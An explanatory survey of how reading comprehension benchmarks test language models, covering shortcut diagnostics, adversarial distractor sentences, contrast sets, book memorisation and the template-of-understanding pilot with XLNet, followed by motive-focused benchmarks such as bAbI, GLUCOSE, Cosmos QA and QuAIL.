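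The researchers also labelled 720 questions by hand, 30 easy and 30 hard from each dataset. In ten of the twelve datasets, hard questions more often needed background knowledge, and easy ones more often needed only word matching. But some hard questions were defective. In ARC Challenge, a set of science exam questions paired with textbook passages, a third of the hard sample had no answer in the passage. In NewsQA, 30% of the hard sample was ambiguous.

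One of their labels covered questions about the author or the passage as a whole. It applied to about a third of the questions in RACE and to some in MCTest and in MCScript, a set of stories about everyday activities. Among the seven datasets that are not multiple choice, the label appeared only in NarrativeQA, and rarely.

### Scrambled passages

In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2019), Sugawara, Inui and colleagues matched each of twelve reading skills with a way of removing the information that the skill uses. For example, they shuffled the words within each sentence to test whether a question needs grammar.

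If a system answers an item correctly both before and after the change, the item can be solved without whatever the change removed. One system is enough to establish this. A wrong answer after the change does not show that the item requires what was removed, because a different system might still have answered correctly.

They applied the changes to ten datasets, using BERT-large, a strong language model of the time. These are the average shares of its original score that it kept:

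| Change to the text | Score kept |
|---|---|
| Remove causal words such as "because" | 99.6% |
| Remove pronouns | 99.1% |
| Shuffle the order of the sentences | 95.4% |
| Keep only content words | 89.2% |
| Shuffle the words within each sentence | 78.5% |
| Replace every word with a code for its part of speech and a number | 47.4% |

The sentence-order result seems the most damaging for anyone who wants to test situation models, since a story told in the wrong order should be harder to follow, but readers can often put the sentences back in order. Someone who reads that a princess was in the forest and then that she climbed out of a tower will probably work out which came first. Readers also infer causes all the time without the word "because". If a system restores the order or cause that a change removed, its success does not show that the question was shallow.

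The researchers knew of this problem and checked for it by hand, using 20 questions each from SQuAD and RACE that BERT had answered correctly. When only content words were left, people could guess the missing function words in 55% of the SQuAD questions, but never needed them to answer. The check did not cover shuffled sentence order, where the lost information seems easiest to restore.

The researchers also tested whether people could solve the altered questions. With only content words, people could solve 95% of the RACE sample and all of the SQuAD sample, so a question can fail this diagnostic and still be answered through ordinary understanding. When all the words of the RACE passages were shuffled, people could solve 6 of the 20 questions and BERT answered 15 correctly. BERT was evidently using cues in the options or the scattered words that people missed or could not use. The sample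 is small, but understanding is unlikely to explain a gap that large. On MCTest, BERT still reached 61.6% accuracy without the question, compared with 87.8% on the full item. Superficial features of the options also helped systems in the Story Cloze Test, which asks for the right ending to a short story.

### Adding a sentence that looks like the answer

Another approach leaves the original passage intact and adds a distracting sentence. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, ended SQuAD paragraphs with an extra sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it.

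Their program made each misleading sentence by first changing the key words of a question. For example, it changed ABC to NBC and domestic to foreign in "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" It then picked a false answer of the right type, "Central Park", and combined it with the altered question to state that the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution. Online workers corrected the grammar, and others rejected any sentence that was ungrammatical or contradicted the true answer.

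In Jia and Liang's test on 1,000 questions, adding a sentence to the passage lowered the average F1 score of 16 published systems from 75.4 to 36.4, and people's from 92.6 to 79.5. The test was a little unfair to both the systems and the people, since the procedure tried up to five sentences on each system and kept the one that lowered its score most. When the added sentence was picked at random from the approved ones, people scored 89.2 and the systems averaged about 47.

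The systems had learned to look for a sentence resembling the question, which had never hurt their scores on ordinary SQuAD items. The result is strong evidence about those systems, which are now nearly a decade old, but it is a weaker test of deep understanding. To avoid the mistake, a reader only has to notice that NBC is not ABC, which takes careful reading of one sentence and no grasp of the whole passage.

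### Changing the facts so that the answer changes

A contrast set comes closer to testing a situation model. Someone who knows the dataset well makes a small edit to a test item so that the right answer changes, and the system has to answer both versions. In an example from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), a woman meets a former lover called Tom, "now a dissolute alcoholic". Asked how often Tom drinks, the system should judge "every other night" a likely answer. In the edited version Tom keeps very healthy habits, and the same answer becomes unlikely.

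A system that ignores the passage gives the same answer both times, so it cannot be right about both. Changing the passage can also expose answers based on general knowledge. For example, an editor could add to the third princess question that the mother had long been urging her daughter to run away. A reader who follows the story would no longer expect the mother to catch her, but a test-taker who relies on how such stories usually go would probably still choose that option.

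Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, five of which test reading. Consistency is the share of sets in which a system answered every version correctly, including the original.

| Dataset | Original score | Score on edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (arithmetic and event order) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| Quoref (who or what a word refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9% |
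| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0% |

The edited items were not much harder for people. Human scores fell from 95.2 to 88.4 on Quoref and from 76.0 to 73.0 on ROPES. In DROP, the answers to questions about which of two events came first had usually matched the order of events in the paragraph, so the editors changed that order or swapped the dates. The system scored 47.3 on these items, compared with 67.5 on items where the editors had added a step of reasoning. It apparently relied on the order of mention rather than a timeline of events.

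The method is quick by the standards of dataset building. Most edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. But the editors changed questions as well as passages, and many edits altered a single local fact. A contrast set tests the situation model only if the edit changes something that matters elsewhere in the story.

### Questions that a hurried reader gets wrong

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) used people instead of systems to look for shortcuts. They hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read whole stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and write multiple-choice questions on them. Five online workers then tried each question. They read the question and options first, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and then had five more seconds to choose. Other workers read the whole text with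 no time limit.

A question counted as hard if most of the hurried workers got it wrong and the unhurried ones agreed on the answer. Writers earned bonuses for hard questions, which made up 3,360 of the final 6,737. The process cost $9.10 per question, many times what SQuAD's workers earned per question.

| Accuracy | All questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| People without a time limit | 93.5% | 89.1% |
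| Best system in 2021 | 55.4% | 46.7% |
| Best system without the text | 43.3% | 38.2% |

Guessing gives 25%, so about 60% of the best system's advantage over guessing came from the question and options alone. Most of the 2021 systems could not read the whole text at once, and later ones have done much better. *RAPTOR* (Sarthi and colleagues, 2024) reported 82.6% on all questions, about 11 points below the human score, using GPT-4 to read passages and summaries that its method had selected from the text.

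The time limit screens out questions that people can answer by searching for a word, but it does not show that the rest require the whole text. A hurried reader can fail because the one relevant sentence is hard to find. The unhurried workers rated how much of the text each question needed. For hard questions, they chose "at least a third" or more in only 26.1% of ratings, against 21.7% for easy ones, and they thought a sentence or two was enough in 18.7%. These ratings are not very reliable, since agreement between workers was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

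Pang and colleagues argue that the questions require reasoning over the full passage, because systems still trailed people by 15 points when given excerpts chosen with the help of the correct answer. But those systems reached 78.3%, and the gap could be due to their weakness as much as the missing text. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) collected questions on passages from seven sources and found no significant effect of passage length or readability on difficulty.

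### Books that the model already knows

Messick's examples of irrelevant ease include a reading passage that some test-takers already know well. Few people taking a reading test have that advantage, but large language models have it with many famous books. Pang and colleagues raised this problem with NarrativeQA, because most of its books and films are famous enough that discussions of them appear in training data. A model might answer a question about such a book without reading the text provided.

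Several recent studies found that how much models remember of a book depends heavily on the book. *Memorization* (2025) had Llama models continue books from memory, and Llama 3 70B came closest to the original on widely copied texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. *OWL* (2025) asked models to restore a character's name deleted from a passage. Accuracy was high for *Alice* and *Of Mice and Men*, and close to zero for less prominent works. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found large differences between models as well as between books.

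These studies probably understate the threat to reading tests, since a model can answer questions without having memorised the exact words. *FictionalQA* (2025) distinguishes memorising a text from memorising its facts, and reports that models very often learn facts without being able to recite any document that contains them. Knowing who killed whom in *Hamlet* is enough to answer many questions about the plot.

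Models can even summarize a book better from memory than from its text. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries of 25 well-known books that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from memory with summaries they wrote from the full text. A language model judge usually preferred the summaries from the full text, but in many comparisons it preferred those from memory for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses*, *The Divine Comedy* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. A good summary of one of these books is therefore weak evidence that a model can read.

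Researchers estimate how much memory contributes by changing the names in a text. *Beyond Math* (2024) replaced the characters' names in story questions with names from a different culture, and three models became less accurate. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) made more systematic changes to 100 Wikipedia excerpts on famous topics, replacing people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones and using rules to keep totals and the order of events consistent. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, all nine models did significantly worse on the invented versions. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7%.

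When the models failed, they rarely gave the real-world answer, so most errors were not simple recall. The familiar text seems to have helped less directly. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points both on reasoning questions and on questions that only required finding a stated fact. That suggests unfamiliar names made the text harder to process in general, which is a different problem from a model skipping the reading. The texts are short and factual, so the effect on novels could be larger or smaller.

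Overlap between training and test books does not always matter. *SitEmb-v1.5* (2025) trained models to search a book for relevant passages, with and without the test books in the training data, and found no measurable gain from including them. But these models only find passages, so remembering a plot helps them less than it would help a model that answers questions.

Designers have three main remedies:

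- **New books.** *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) introduced NoCha, which uses 67 recently published novels. Readers of each book wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false, that differ only in one piece of false information. The 1,001 pairs cost $3,330. The protection wears off, however, as later models train on text that includes those novels or reviews of them.
- **Unreleased books.** *MEMENTO* (2026) notes that over 30% of the books in NovelQA, a set of questions about whole novels, are not publicly available. This should protect against memory for longer, but other researchers cannot easily inspect such items.
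- **Altered books.** Changing names is cheap and works on any text. The plot stays the same, though, and a model may recognise *Hamlet* whatever the prince is called. Changing the events as well gives better protection, and turns the book into a kind of contrast set.

If a new story follows the conventions of its genre, a model may guess much of the plot without having seen the book or anything written about it.

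### How far the diagnostics can be trusted

If a question fails a diagnostic, a shortcut to the answer exists, but this does not show that any particular reader took it. A person who reads the whole passage about Sony also answers "November 2014". Because both understanding and guessing can produce the correct answer, the score is not reliable evidence of understanding. It also does not show that a system that answered correctly failed to understand.

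Passing is even weaker evidence. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning they can show that a system fails to track the right answer but cannot confirm that it succeeds, because nobody can write every relevant variation. They add that the same limit applies to ordinary test sets and to distracting sentences. A question might require the passage, pass the shuffling test and be too hard for a hurried reader, yet still depend on one obscure sentence.

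Some of these results also stay valid longer than others. If a 2019 system could answer a question with the sentences shuffled, the question will always be solvable that way. But if no shortcut worked on a question in 2019, a stronger model may still find one, so designers need to repeat the checks with current models. Low scores on contrast sets or with distracting sentences describe only the systems tested, and newer systems may well do better.

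A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as a shortcut. Sugawara and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that a pattern is a bias if it holds only in one dataset, but common sense if it holds in everyday life. Readers need common sense to build a situation model, so a filter that removes every question it helps answer would also remove good questions. They suggest choosing situations in which the usual expectation is wrong, so that a reader has to combine background knowledge with what the particular text says.

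The diagnostics mostly rule out wrong accounts of how a system reached a correct answer. Sugawara and colleagues propose getting direct evidence of the intended process from questions that depend on one another. For example, a reader who can explain where the princess went after escaping should also be able to say who escaped and from where. HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions draw on several paragraphs, also asks systems to identify the sentences that support the answer. Designers can also ask for a full explanation, the nearest equivalent to having people think aloud. But a model may write a sound explanation that played no part in how it reached its answer, so the explanation needs checking too.

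## What does a test look like when it starts from the content of a story?

A set of linked questions can show how a reader reached an answer only if someone has first decided what the reader should know. Dunietz and colleagues proposed their template of understanding to decide this for short stories. A person answers the template's four kinds of question in full for a particular story. The test questions come from these answers, called a record of understanding.

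Their running example is a fragment about a dog named Rover. It is raining when Allie arrives. Rover runs out of the door, barks when he feels the rain, and runs straight back inside.

| Kind of question | What it covers | An answer for Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where people and things are over time, how they are oriented, and where events happen | Rover is in the yard from when he runs out until he runs back in |
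| Temporal | Which events happen, in what order, and how long each state lasts | It is still raining at the end |
| Causal | How events and states lead mechanically to others | Rover feels the rain because he is in the yard and not in the house |
| Motivational | How beliefs, desires and emotions lead characters to act | Rover runs inside because he would rather not get rained on |

Their partial record for Rover has no causal entry, so the one in the table is an added illustration. The answer about the rain at the end comes from their record, although no sentence in the story states it.

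For causes and motives, Dunietz and colleagues draw on both the event-indexing model and Schank and Abelson's 1977 book, which treats causal chains, plans and goals as essential to understanding more than one sentence at a time. Sang and colleagues point out that earlier language-processing research already used spatial, temporal and causal questions, so motivational questions were the main addition.

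Dunietz and colleagues present the template as a minimum. It leaves out, for example, how a story resembles other stories and most questions that require counting. They argue that a system can often work out a count from answers it already has. One of their examples is a real medical note about a woman who tried three anti-estrogen drugs after breast cancer, gave up each because of side effects, and later tried the third again. A company looking for trial participants might want to know how many times she had stopped and started. To answer correctly, a system needs the right timeline, from which it can count the episodes.

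The template can also call for an answer that leaves something open. In an invented legal example, a hunter follows a deer onto private land, breaks his wrist on a crumbling wall and demands $10,000 from the owner. He claims that he did not see the boundary sign. The expected answer to why he claims this is that he wants people to believe he trespassed by accident, either because he did or because he trespassed on purpose and wants to hide it. A system that picked one of these reasons would be going beyond the text.

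### Why Rover ran inside

People accept many answers to a "why" question. Asked "Why did Rover come inside?", they might accept that it was raining, that he felt the rain, that dogs dislike rain, or that the door was open. A test needs a rule for which of these to expect. Dunietz and colleagues draw on philosophers' work on causation and social scientists' work on explanation, and treat every "why" question as a contrast. The question about Rover then means "Why did he come inside rather than stay where he was?"

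The answer to a "why" question depends on the alternative being contrasted. If John is walking carefully, he may be walking rather than standing still because he has a train to catch, and walking carefully rather than normally because there is ice on the pavement. People seldom state the alternative because listeners usually supply a sensible one.

The answer is then a causal chain that runs through two parallel worlds, the one in the story and one where things went differently.

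| Link in the chain | Realised world | Alternative world |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Rover runs inside | Rover stays put |
| Where that leaves him | Inside | Outside |
| What the rain does | It does not fall on him | It falls on him |

The chain ends with Rover preferring the middle column to the right-hand one. Each link needs its own explanation, combining facts from the story with general knowledge. Rover starts outside, and running to a place gets you there. It is raining, and rain falls on things that are outdoors. Rover would rather stay dry because most dogs would. The explanation stops when it reaches general knowledge of this kind. The record uses eight statements to explain this one action.

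In a chain of mechanical causes, every link is something that happened. A plant looks brown rather than green because it is unhealthy rather than healthy, and it is unhealthy because it gets little light rather than a lot. In a motivational chain, the links between the action and the preference are what the character expects to happen, so the chain can be correct even when the character's plan fails. Mr. Green, the driver in the hotel story, stops for the old man because he expects to learn the way to his hotel. That explanation is still correct even though he ends up at the old man's house instead.

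This makes the template more demanding than a list of question types might suggest. A reader who answers "because it was raining" has given only one of the eight facts in the chain. To give them all, the reader has to know what Rover wanted, what he expected to happen and what would have happened otherwise. This knowledge is a large part of what psychologists call a situation model.

### Where annotators agreed

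If two careful people write very different records for the same story, neither record is a fair standard for marking a system. Dunietz and colleagues therefore ran a pilot in which five annotators worked on 12 stories while the researchers repeatedly revised the guidelines.

Agreement on spatial facts improved when annotators drew a rough sketch of each scene and then turned it into sentences. Drawing seemed to help them notice facts the text only implies, and some found it less tiring. On temporal questions they generally agreed about what had happened and in what order, and differed mainly over which unstated events to include. (Did Allie open the door? The story doesn't mention it, but Rover got out.)

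Causes and motives gave less trouble than the researchers had expected. The annotators made similar causal claims and wrote general rules at a similar level of detail. They differed in how they divided a causal chain into steps, sometimes left out rules or facts that seemed self-evident, and occasionally chose different contrasts.

These observations are encouraging, but Dunietz and colleagues report no inter-annotator agreement figures. The guidelines also changed during the pilot, so it is hard to tell how well new annotators would agree on new stories using the final version.

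### Weighting what people mention

To handle the remaining differences, Dunietz and colleagues suggest borrowing the pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau (2004) developed for judging summaries in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*. It is based on the observation that several different summaries of the same material can be equally good. Several people each write a summary, and an annotator breaks the summaries into small units of content and weights each unit by the number of people who included it. In Nenkova and Passonneau's example, four people summarised news reports about the Lockerbie bombing. All four wrote that two Libyans had been accused of it, so that unit has a weight of 4. The year of the indictment, 1991, has a weight of 3 because three people included it.

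The score for a new summary is

P = D / Max

Here D is the total weight of the units in the new summary, and Max is the highest total that any summary with the same number of units could reach. Units that nobody else mentioned count as zero.

In an invented example, five annotators explain why Rover ran inside. All five mention that it was raining and that he was outside, four mention that he would rather not get rained on, and one mentions that he dislikes getting wet. The answer "It was raining and he dislikes getting wet" totals 5 + 1 = 6. The highest possible total for two units is 5 + 5 = 10, so the answer scores 0.6. The answer "It was raining and he was outside" scores 1.0, although it leaves out what Rover wanted.

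This happens because the method treats units as independent. Nenkova and Passonneau knew that some units depend on others but chose to ignore this, which does little harm in scoring news summaries. For a causal chain, though, a test should mainly check that dependence. The formula also favors short answers, since an answer with only one top-weight unit scores 1.0. This is less of a problem for their summaries, which all had about 100 words, but answers to questions would need a fixed length or a comparison with the whole record.

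A more awkward problem is that the template is meant to test facts people find too obvious to mention, but weighting facts by how many people mention them gives those facts the lowest weight. Dunietz and colleagues hope that more examples and training will stop annotators from leaving out the obvious. That may well work, but the weights would then partly reflect the training.

The pyramid method also needs several records for each story. Nenkova and Passonneau found that scores became stable only with at least five summaries, and that with one summary, the score of the same text could vary by as much as 0.5. Nobody has checked how many records are needed, so it may be more or fewer than five.

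Someone still has to compare a system's answers with the weighted record. In 2020 the automatic measures for free text mostly compared words, so Dunietz and colleagues preferred human judges, who could check each point or ask about it in several ways. They also considered skipping the record and having people choose the better of two answers, since gaps are easier to notice next to a fuller answer. For their experiment, though, they used multiple choice, which they consider easy to score but inadequate in the long run.

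### Two stories and 201 questions

Dunietz and colleagues took the first two narrative stories, including the Mr. Green story, from the development set of the RACE exams. An annotator wrote a rough record for each story and a question for every statement in that record, then worked with several others on the wrong options. Some wrong options altered a few words of the right answer to change its meaning. Others used words from the passage, or words that often go with those in the question.

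RACE has five questions on the Mr. Green story, and they are not especially shallow. One tests whether the reader understands the old man's motive for saying nothing as the two men passed the hotel. Another requires subtracting nine miles from twelve to find how far the hotel was from where they met. But the questions have limited coverage. None is about who was in the car at first or who was at the house shortly after the story ends.

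The exam's questions about reasons also don't go far enough. RACE's answer is that Mr. Green stopped his car because he saw an old man. That is true, but drivers often pass old men without stopping. The new questions cover more of his reasons. He stopped to ask the man something he didn't know, hoping the man could tell him where the hotel was. Another question tests the general rule behind that hope, that people usually know the area they are in.

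In one story, an old man tells Mr. Green to turn round and drive back nine miles, and he will see the hotel on the left. One of the spatial questions is which side the hotel was on when Mr. Green passed it on the way out. The text never gives the answer, but a reader with a connected picture of the scene can infer that it was on the right. This is a good test of a spatial model, though perhaps not of ordinary reading, in which people seldom build detailed layouts.

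Dunietz and colleagues put each question in a "variant group" with at least one other question that asked for the same information in different words. In one group, one question is what actually happened when the two men drove together (they came to a small house), and another is how the man's directions turned out (they led to where he wanted to go). To imitate a suspicious examiner who asks again, the researchers gave credit for a group only if a system answered every version correctly.

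The finished test had 201 questions in 98 variant groups, with an average of 5.1 options per question. About 71% of the questions were causal or motivational. The researchers gave the test to XLNet, a large language model from 2019 that they had trained further on RACE. XLNet scored 81.75% on the RACE exam questions, within five points of the best single model at the time.

| | XLNet | Chance | People | Share of gap closed |
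|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each question counted separately** | 37% | 15% | 96% | 27% |
| Spatial and temporal | 33% | 20% | 93% | 18% |
| Causal and motivational | 38% | 13% | 97% | 30% |
| **Every version in a group correct** | 20% | 4% | 93% | 18% |
| Spatial and temporal | 14% | 5% | 90% | 11% |
| Causal and motivational | 23% | 5% | 95% | 20% |

The last column shows how much of the gap between chance and the human score XLNet closed. On single questions, it closed 22 points (37 − 15) of an 81-point gap (96 − 15), or 27%. On variant groups, it closed 16 of 89 points, or 18%. Chance on single questions is below the 20% expected with five options because the researchers split longer questions into sets of four options, and XLNet had to choose the right answer in every set.

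### How much the result supports

XLNet's score fell by 17 points when Dunietz and colleagues counted groups of questions, while people's fell by only 3. They call XLNet's performance brittle, but the comparison is not quite fair because people who get 96% of the questions right can lose only about 4 points when questions are paired. The share of the gap closed is a better guide, since it would have been about the same on both measures if XLNet had known some answers and guessed the rest. It fell from 27% to 18%, so some of the apparent knowledge depended on the wording.

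The overall shortfall is too large to be luck with the questions, but the smaller differences in the table are not reliable. There were fewer than 60 spatial and temporal questions, so a five-point gap between them and the rest could easily be chance. All the questions are about just two stories, so a feature of either one, such as the trick in the Mr. Green story, could have a large effect on the score.

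The human score comes from two of the researchers' colleagues, who have non-technical degrees and got 96% and 91% of the variant groups right. Their results are enough to show that attentive readers can find the answers, but not how well a typical reader would do.

The contrast with the exam score of 81.75% is also less direct than it looks. Dunietz and colleagues do not report XLNet's score on RACE's own questions about these two stories, so the two results come from different sets of stories as well as different questions. They also wrote many of the wrong options to mislead a system that matches words. This was a reasonable way to test for understanding, and the options did not fool people, but it means that the low score partly measures how easily such options mislead XLNet.

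They did not report a partial-input baseline, and some items look answerable without the stories. One asks why the old man offered to show the way instead of giving directions, and the right option explains the difference between the two phrases. A question about how the men sat in the car includes the option that the car was inside the men. Such shortcuts would raise scores, so they can't explain a low one, but they would make a high score from a stronger model hard to interpret.

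Dunietz and colleagues tested only XLNet, but concluded that existing systems in general did not understand stories as the template requires. That inference was sensible in 2020, because the other leading systems resembled XLNet and had no feature likely to help. XLNet's failure is only weak evidence about the much more capable models that followed.

### What happened to the idea

Dunietz and colleagues worked at Elemental Cognition, a company that David Ferrucci founded to build machines that understand what they read. In 2020 they wrote that they were refining the template, the scoring and the systems, and building larger collections of questions. The company also promised to continue the work when it announced the results. It reported that a near-leading system had answered 20% of the questions, but that figure is for variant groups. Elemental Cognition now sells software for business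 decisions, in which language models translate between users and a separate reasoning engine.

No one seems to have published a full dataset built on the template or a rerun of the 201 questions on a later model. Cost is a likely reason. *What's my model inside of?* (2024) cites Dunietz and colleagues on the importance of story understanding, but says that collecting enough detailed annotation from people is too expensive.

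The closest large dataset is *GLUCOSE* (Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues, 2020), which came from the same company a few months later. It contains about 670,000 explanations of events in short stories, which online workers wrote by completing partly written sentences. Each entry pairs a statement about the story with a general rule, much as Rover's record pairs his dislike of rain with that of most dogs. The explanations cover ten dimensions of cause, including motives and emotions. *GLUCOSE* shows that large-scale collection is possible when the task is narrower and more structured, but it does not test everything a reader should know about one story.

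Others generated stories with programs to avoid the cost. Dunietz and colleagues had identified parts of bAbI, a set of tiny simulated stories about characters moving around, as the closest match to their proposal, though they found its texts unrealistically simple. *Dyna-bAbI* (2021) turned bAbI into a generator of new tests that check whether systems can handle unfamiliar combinations of familiar tasks. *CogME* (2021) applied the idea of a template to stories told in video, and concluded that video needs quite different templates from text.

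The closest thing to a rerun used a different story and older questions. In 1976 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed challenging language-understanding programs with a list of questions about a short newspaper report. In the report, robbers push a furniture salesman, Mr. Hug, down a lift shaft and try to crush him with the lift. In *What Can a Generative Language Model Answer About a Passage?*, Summers-Stay, Bonial and Voss (2021) put 25 of McCarthy's questions to versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. The best version got 21 right, though the marking was debatable in about five cases. It did well on questions about motives, answering, for example, that Mr. Hug handed over the money because he was afraid the robbers would kill him.

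The same model had trouble with time and with small changes in wording. It answered that the lift reached the springs at the bottom of the shaft before Mr. Hug had finished falling. When asked who was in the store during the events, it included the robber who worked the lift, but it named the same robber when asked who was *not* there. Variant groups would have caught that contradiction. Even so, only a year after the XLNet pilot, a general-purpose model could give sensible free-text answers about what a character was thinking.

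Later evidence is stronger, although it comes from other tests. *Text understanding in GPT-4 versus humans* (2025) used a standard discourse comprehension test that asks yes/no questions about information stated or implied in short, mildly humorous stories. GPT-4 scored slightly higher than people, though people did so well that they left little room for a difference. It also did considerably better than students on harder passages from admission tests. Yes/no questions can be answered without giving a causal chain, so a system could pass this test and still explain poorly why Rover ran inside.

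In contrast, *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) found that models handle time and cause in stories differently from people. Its experiments covered word completion, open questions about causes, and whether sentences present an action as finished or still under way. Such differences are not always errors, but they make the temporal and causal parts of the template the most interesting to try on current models. A fair trial would need new stories, because the Mr. Green story and many of its questions have been public since 2020 with the answers marked.

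## Do benchmarks test understanding of characters' goals and plans?

Most of the questions in the XLNet pilot concerned causes and motives, but the pilot covered only two stories. Several much larger benchmarks also ask why characters act. These benchmarks differ in how much understanding a correct answer requires, partly because understanding a character's goals involves several skills. An invented story can help distinguish these skills.

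Nadia has a big dinner with her parents. Her brother Tom is out, as he is every Thursday, at a chess club he never talks about. A classmate has told Nadia that a boy in an apron at the noodle bar looks just like him. At nine she walks to the noodle bar, orders soup, leaves it untouched and watches the kitchen door.

| Skill | A question about Nadia | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a stated motive | Why did she go to the noodle bar? (The story adds that she wanted to see whether Tom worked there.) | Find the sentence |
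| Inferring an unstated motive | Why did she go? (The story stays as it is.) | Combine the classmate's remark, the big dinner and the untouched soup |
| Tracking a goal | Why does she go back a week later, after seeing only the cook? | Remember that she still hasn't found out |
| Judging a plan | Would watching the kitchen door work if Tom delivered food by bicycle? | Work out whether her steps lead to her goal |

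A motive is whatever leads a character to act, usually a goal and the desire or feeling behind it. Most benchmarks test whether a system can name or infer a motive, and few test whether it can track a goal or judge a plan.

### Simulated characters and five-sentence stories

The simplest design is one of the twenty tasks in bAbI, which Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. The simulated characters follow rules such as looking for food when they are hungry. In the published example, the text states that John is hungry, goes to the kitchen and picks up an apple, and that Daniel is hungry too. The system has to answer that John went to the kitchen because he was hungry and that Daniel will go there too.

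A memory network, a system that stores each sentence and looks up the ones relevant to a question, answered every question in the motive task correctly. It needed only 250 training examples to pass 95%. A much simpler baseline, which learns to link short word sequences to answers, scored 76%, its best result on any of the twenty tasks and well above its average of 34%. The motive task was therefore the one that required the least beyond word patterns. Weston and colleagues offered the tasks as prerequisites, arguing that a system that fails one will probably fail on real text too, but that a system that passes them all may still be far from full reasoning.

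*Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense Stories* (Rashkin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2018) used ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life written by online workers. Other workers annotated 15,000 of these stories sentence by sentence. For each character, they first decided whether the character was acting on purpose, since accidents such as tripping have no motive. If so, they described the motive in their own words. For a third of the stories, they also chose categories from two psychological theories, Abraham Maslow's five levels of need and a finer list of 19 motives. In a story about a cousin who turns out to be a slob, a worker wrote that the narrator's action in the opening sentence came from wanting "to have company", and classed this as love and family.

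The systems had to predict the categories. The best system's F1 score, which balances missed labels against wrong ones, was 35.2 on Maslow's five levels, compared with 13.0 for random labelling. Systems did best on physical needs, especially food. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that this is because these motives go with a small set of concrete actions, such as cooking and eating. The rest of the story helped only a little. One system's score rose from 28.4 with the sentence alone to 32.1 when it also had the earlier sentences about the character.

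The workers' agreement on Maslow's categories was only about 0.3 after correction for chance. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the measure treats similar motives, such as rest and serenity, as entirely different. But a system could score low either because it understands motives poorly or because people don't agree on the right answers.

GLUCOSE, which also draws on ROCStories, removes disagreement by limiting how workers can word their explanations. For motives, they could choose from only three verbs (feel, want and like). In one story, a boy called Gage is riding his bike when a car turns in front of him. He turns sharply, falls off and skins his knee. One worker explained Gage's turn as "Gage wants safety", with the general rule that someone who wants safety moves away from something dangerous. Mostafazadeh and colleagues had people rate systems' explanations from 0 to 3.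 On motives, the language model GPT-2 scored 1.0 before training on GLUCOSE and 2.3 after it. A stronger model did better still, and it nearly matched people on many of the ten dimensions of explanation.

However, an explanation entered the test set only if three workers had written it in nearly the same words. This gives the test clear right answers but favours motives that are easy to guess. Three people will easily agree that Gage wants safety. They are much less likely to describe Nadia's reason for going to the noodle bar in matching words, so a question about her would probably not have been included.

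### Motives in blogs and fiction

*Cosmos QA* (Huang, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) uses messier texts, about 22,000 passages from personal blogs, averaging 70 tokens. Paid online workers wrote multiple-choice questions about them that require common sense. In a sample of 500 questions, 16% were about motives. In one passage the writer clears two cupboards, throws away old food and mentions that Dustin's parents like to drop off boxes of food. The question is why the writer decided to clean, and the correct answer is that more food was coming and needed room. One system's answer was that the writer was tired of having food in the house, and another's was that the writer and Dustin had split up.

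People got 94.0% of the questions right, and the best system of 2019 got 68.4%. The researchers also gave BERT only part of each item:

| What BERT saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage, question and options | 67.1% |
| Passage and options | 64.5% |
| Question and options | 55.9% |
| Options only | 40.3% |

BERT scored 55.9% without the passage, where guessing gives 25%, so it kept about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. Yet Huang and colleagues had screened for questions that could be answered this way, replacing the right option with "None of the above" where a worker judged that a question needed no passage or no common sense. BERT may have been poor at using the passage, in which case the difference between its two scores understates how much the passage could help. But many of the questions or their options must have contained clues to the answer for BERT to score so far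 above chance without it. The scores aren't broken down by question type, so the motive questions may be better or worse than the rest.

In *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering*, Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues (2020) built QuAIL to see such differences. It has about 15,000 questions, split roughly equally among nine types, on 800 texts of 300 to 350 words from fiction, news, blogs and personal stories. One type covers what characters think or feel about something, which they call belief states. Questions such as "Why did John eat the cake?" are classed as causality.

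Their printed example is from a fantasy story. Three hunters, Char, Lorfel and Ranur, have just killed a beast. Char asks whether it hurt either of the others, and Ranur admits that it bit him. Char then shoots Ranur through the heart. The belief question is who was concerned about his companions' injuries, and a reader can find the answer, Char, from one line of dialogue. The shooting is the most puzzling act in the passage, and a reader has to infer the reason for it, which is that the bite would have led to something worse. None of the nine printed questions is about why Char shot his friend, although one tests whether the reader realises that the bite is dangerous.

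Text Machine Lab's *Question Answering for Artificial Intelligence (QuAIL)* (2020), a post by the same group with later results, reports that BERT answered about 56% of belief questions correctly. Two volunteers agreed with the question writers at 0.62 on the chance-corrected scale, and at 0.85 when they saw only questions that require general knowledge. The post sets these figures side by side, but BERT's is not corrected for chance. Corrected for guessing among four options, it is about 0.41, clearly below the volunteers' scores.

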